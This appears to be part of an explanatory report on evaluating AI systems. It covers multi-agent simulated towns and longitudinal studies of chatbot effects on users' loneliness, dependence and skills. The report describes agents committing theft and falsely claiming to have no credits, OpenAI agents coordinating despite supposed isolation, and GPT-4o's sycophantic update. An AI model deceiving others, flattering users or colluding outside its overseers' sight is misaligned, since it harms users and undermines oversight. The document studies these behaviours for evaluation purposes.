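|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
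| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, and the company's web page counts 352. Neither explains the difference.

Totals can also mislead because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok agents were all dead after about four days, so they committed about 46 crimes a day, the same rate as the Gemini agents. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also didn't do what was necessary to survive, and all died within a week.

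The Claude town had the best record on crime but the worst on honesty. Its agents repeatedly asked others for credits, the town's currency, and said they had none left when the records showed they still had some. To find such cases, the researchers had a model search every logged action for signs of deception, then checked its flags against the records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, and some of the others were truthful reports of real thefts.

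The mixed town is the most relevant to whether a model behaves the same way when it lives with different models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. For Gemini agents, the rates were 5.3% and 4.2%. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town.

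These comparisons are suggestive, but Akkil and colleagues report figures from only one representative run of each version and make no statistical claims. They did run every version several times, and they say that the general outcomes were consistent. The Grok figure for the mixed town comes from three agents, one of which committed nine of the ten violations. One Claude agent committed all three Claude violations, possibly in one quarrel. The company's web page describes these three violations in strong terms, as Claude agents in the mixed town having "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft".

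The paper also suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. The web page gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died. Emergence AI has an interest in showing that its simulation reveals what ordinary tests miss, but it has published the prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its results. The four models were also cheaper versions, and their developers' strongest models might behave differently.

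*Agents of Chaos* (2026) connected six agents to real software, whereas a simulated town has no real email accounts or files. Four of the agents shared one Discord server and two shared another. They had persistent memory, could run commands on a computer, and answered routine emails without asking their owners. They could also edit their own operating instructions. A test on the first day might therefore not describe the system a week later, even if nobody had updated the model.

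Evidence also comes from outside planned experiments. METR's August 2026 investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that many of OpenAI's agents had communicated and acted together, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Why testing each agent separately isn't enough

Agents in a group read each other's messages, so each agent's behaviour affects the inputs of the others. Testing an agent alone measures how it responds to messages the evaluator chose, which may be very different from those it gets from nine other agents competing for credits.

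Copying can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose each violation leads to m further violations, on average, because other agents imitate it or retaliate. A single original violation then produces a total of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and violations continue until something else stops them, such as the agents' deaths. Testing agents separately can measure how often they commit the original violation, but not m. A group can also restrain its members, as may have happened to the Grok agents in the mixed town.

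A group's performance depends on whether its members make the same mistakes, even if they never interact. Suppose three monitors watch an agent, and each misses 20% of its violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given violation 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they are copies of one model with identical blind spots, all three miss it 20% of the time. Each monitor's individual score is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of the same one by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing.

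Testing every group isn't practical. Four models can fill ten roles in 4¹⁰ ways, or just over a million, and Akkil and colleagues tested five. Evaluators can instead test the mixtures they expect people to use, including some with an agent that deliberately breaks the rules. Akkil and colleagues suggest watching the early days closely, because their five towns had clearly diverged within the first week. If this held for other groups, evaluators could save money by stopping many runs early, but five towns are too few to show that it does.

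Akkil and colleagues also recommend limits enforced by software, so that an agent can't carry out a prohibited action whatever it or its neighbours decide. Such limits don't weaken as a run gets longer, but they cover only actions that designers thought to prohibit and that a program can recognise. The town's software could have blocked every attempt at arson by removing one tool. The false pleas for credits would have been much harder to block, because the agents made them with the same messaging tools they used for everything else.

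## How are effects on users measured over months?

Models can also change their users, who may come to depend on a chatbot for company, adopt new beliefs or lose a skill through lack of practice. As with drift in agents, each exchange can look fine on its own. A reply that comforts someone after a quarrel with a friend is usually harmless, but after a hundred such replies that person may be less inclined to call the friend.

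A single session can miss an effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people in the UK talk to warmer or colder versions of a model. After a month of weekday conversations, those with the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 percentage points. The difference was not significant among people who had only one conversation.

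People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with what the researchers are testing. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more useful with each session whether or not it was personalised to them. A study of the personalised version alone might have credited the personalisation. Researchers therefore compare changes between groups:

effect = change among users − change in the comparison group

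Suppose users' average loneliness score falls from 2.2 to 2.1 over a spring term, while non-users' falls from 2.2 to 2.0. The users are less lonely than before, but the chatbot may have made them 0.1 points lonelier than they would have been without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning overly flattering or agreeable. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

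OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's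 instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

People probably did like the model, as the A/B test indicated, but the test didn't measure whether the model was good for them or whether they would still like it a month later. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Kirk and colleagues later measured how misleading early reactions can be. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions of their model 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

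OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the metrics looked good, and would sometimes have volunteers try a model before its release. These changes make it more likely that somebody notices a sycophantic model, but none of them measures how it affects users over months.

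### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A month before that update, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked the 981 participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though some talked for less. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time with other people on a scale from 0 to 5, and both emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes harm) on scales from 1 to 5.

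On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something other than the chatbot, such as the time of year, could have caused these changes.

The assigned conditions made little difference. Compared with text, the engaging voice lowered loneliness by 0.03 and emotional dependence by 0.11. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 and lowered dependence by 0.06.

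The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but the differences in loneliness could easily be chance. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, and each form of chatbot had roughly 330 users. Even if starting scores predict final ones as well as the paper's coefficient of 0.88 suggests, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.03. The effect on dependence is less likely to be chance, though it is one of 16 comparisons. The researchers also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the assigned condition. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so the adjusted figures leave out any effect of the voice that came from longer use.

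People chose how much to talk to the chatbot, from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Because people weren't assigned to heavy use, these associations don't establish that it caused the differences. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

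Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of the assigned topics in the same trial, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. The share of people who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 32% to 43% among those given personal topics and from 25% to 34% among those with a free choice of topic. It stayed at about 20% among those given non-personal topics.

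The groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that the analysis left out more than 1,500 of the 2,539 people enrolled, for missing surveys, skipping daily tasks and similar reasons. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but such exclusions can leave groups that differ in other ways. The trial also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

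### Larger and longer studies

Kirk and colleagues' trial was twice as large, with 2,028 adults who matched the UK census. The researchers altered the inner workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder ones did, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People assigned to discuss their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

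Averages can hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If a chatbot made 5% of its users one point lonelier on the MIT trial's scale and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 points. A trial would need about 3,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Adjusting for starting scores could reduce this to about 840 per group.

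Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, and the neutral group at 5.70. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how open they were to being wrong. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

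Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effects by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. Half were to give up AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours didn't change significantly. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

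This design will become more useful as people who have never used AI get harder to find. But participants know what they have given up and may expect to feel different. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may be why only 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If people who felt better were more likely to leave the one-day group, the remaining members would make that group seem lonelier than it was. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed some of the most dependent users.

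*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those using the chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people. The study can't show which came first, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the second survey. Well over half the original participants didn't return for that survey, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to do so.

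Some chatbots seem to help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial at US universities in which loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students given a chatbot designed to support wellbeing.

### Testing for lost skills

Uplift studies test people while they are using a model. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them again without the model. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. When the students later took an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

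Other results are mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading left people less accurate and quicker to give up once the help ended. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm just after a work task, and less-educated participants kept some of their gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains lasted among people who had asked for explanations but disappeared among those who had asked for finished text. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

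All of these experiments tested people within minutes or weeks. The longest study, reported in a working paper, followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the study estimated that students' homework scores rose and their exam scores fell after they adopted AI, and that they later scored lower on entrance examinations. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so whatever led them to adopt it may also have affected their grades.

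### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Speed | Privacy | Evidence about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | High | Weeks or months | Participants consent, but may share intimate details | Strong for whatever the researchers assign |
| Following users over time | Moderate | A year or more | Much the same as a trial | Weak, because people choose their own use |
| Analysing real conversations | Low for a company that has the logs | Days | Many people's private conversations, often without specific consent | Weak, and the logs rarely show life offline |
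| Simulated users | Low | Hours | Needs no real person's data | Strong for how the model behaves, none for how people change |

Payments to participants give a rough idea of the costs. Zhao and colleagues would have paid about $40,000 if everybody had finished and followed the rules, while Zhang and colleagues' year-long study cost about $9,100. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

Researchers can use conversation logs to correct people's memories of how much they used AI. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Researchers can also use logs to decide what to test next. In the MIT trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI for personal matters afterwards. But people who already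 felt drawn to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings, giving it more to validate.

A simulated user is a model that plays a person, often with an invented history and personality. If 1,000 of them each had 20 conversations of 5,000 tokens with a chatbot, writing those 100 million tokens would cost $4,000 at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2. An evaluator could learn overnight whether the chatbot becomes more flattering as it remembers more about somebody. However, a simulated user has no real social life that could suffer, so if it reports feeling lonelier in week four, that is the simulating model's prediction of what a person would say. Evaluators could check such predictions by simulating a past trial, provided the simulating model hasn't read its results.

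### When the model changes first

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, a four-week study has about a 40% chance of including an update, and a year-long study would include about five. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models between their two surveys, so they may have studied several models.

Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version, but that version soon becomes outdated. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A model can also change while keeping its name. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 was not the one used in the MIT trial.

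A finding is more likely to apply to a new model if it has already held for several. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with a stranger or an AI. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, one with GPT-4o and the next with Claude Opus 4.6.

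Results can also carry over to new models if researchers measure the trait that causes the effect. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on a scale where their own model ranged from −1 to +1, and attachment peaked at about 0.5. A developer could score a new model on this scale in a day and treat a score close to 0.5 as an early warning. This assumes that people respond to the trait the same way whichever model shows it, which nobody has tested on the strongest models.

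The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to a new model. The new model may have a better memory, a more natural voice or the ability to act without being asked, and its users may talk to it for an hour a day instead of five minutes. Effects on skills may change most, because a more capable model can do more of the work people used to practise on.

Researchers can reuse the questionnaires, recruitment methods and starting measurements. A developer or public body could keep a standing group of volunteers and give each new model to some of them, chosen at random, a few weeks before the rest. The comparison would end when everyone had the new model, so it could detect early changes in loneliness or dependence but not those that take a year.
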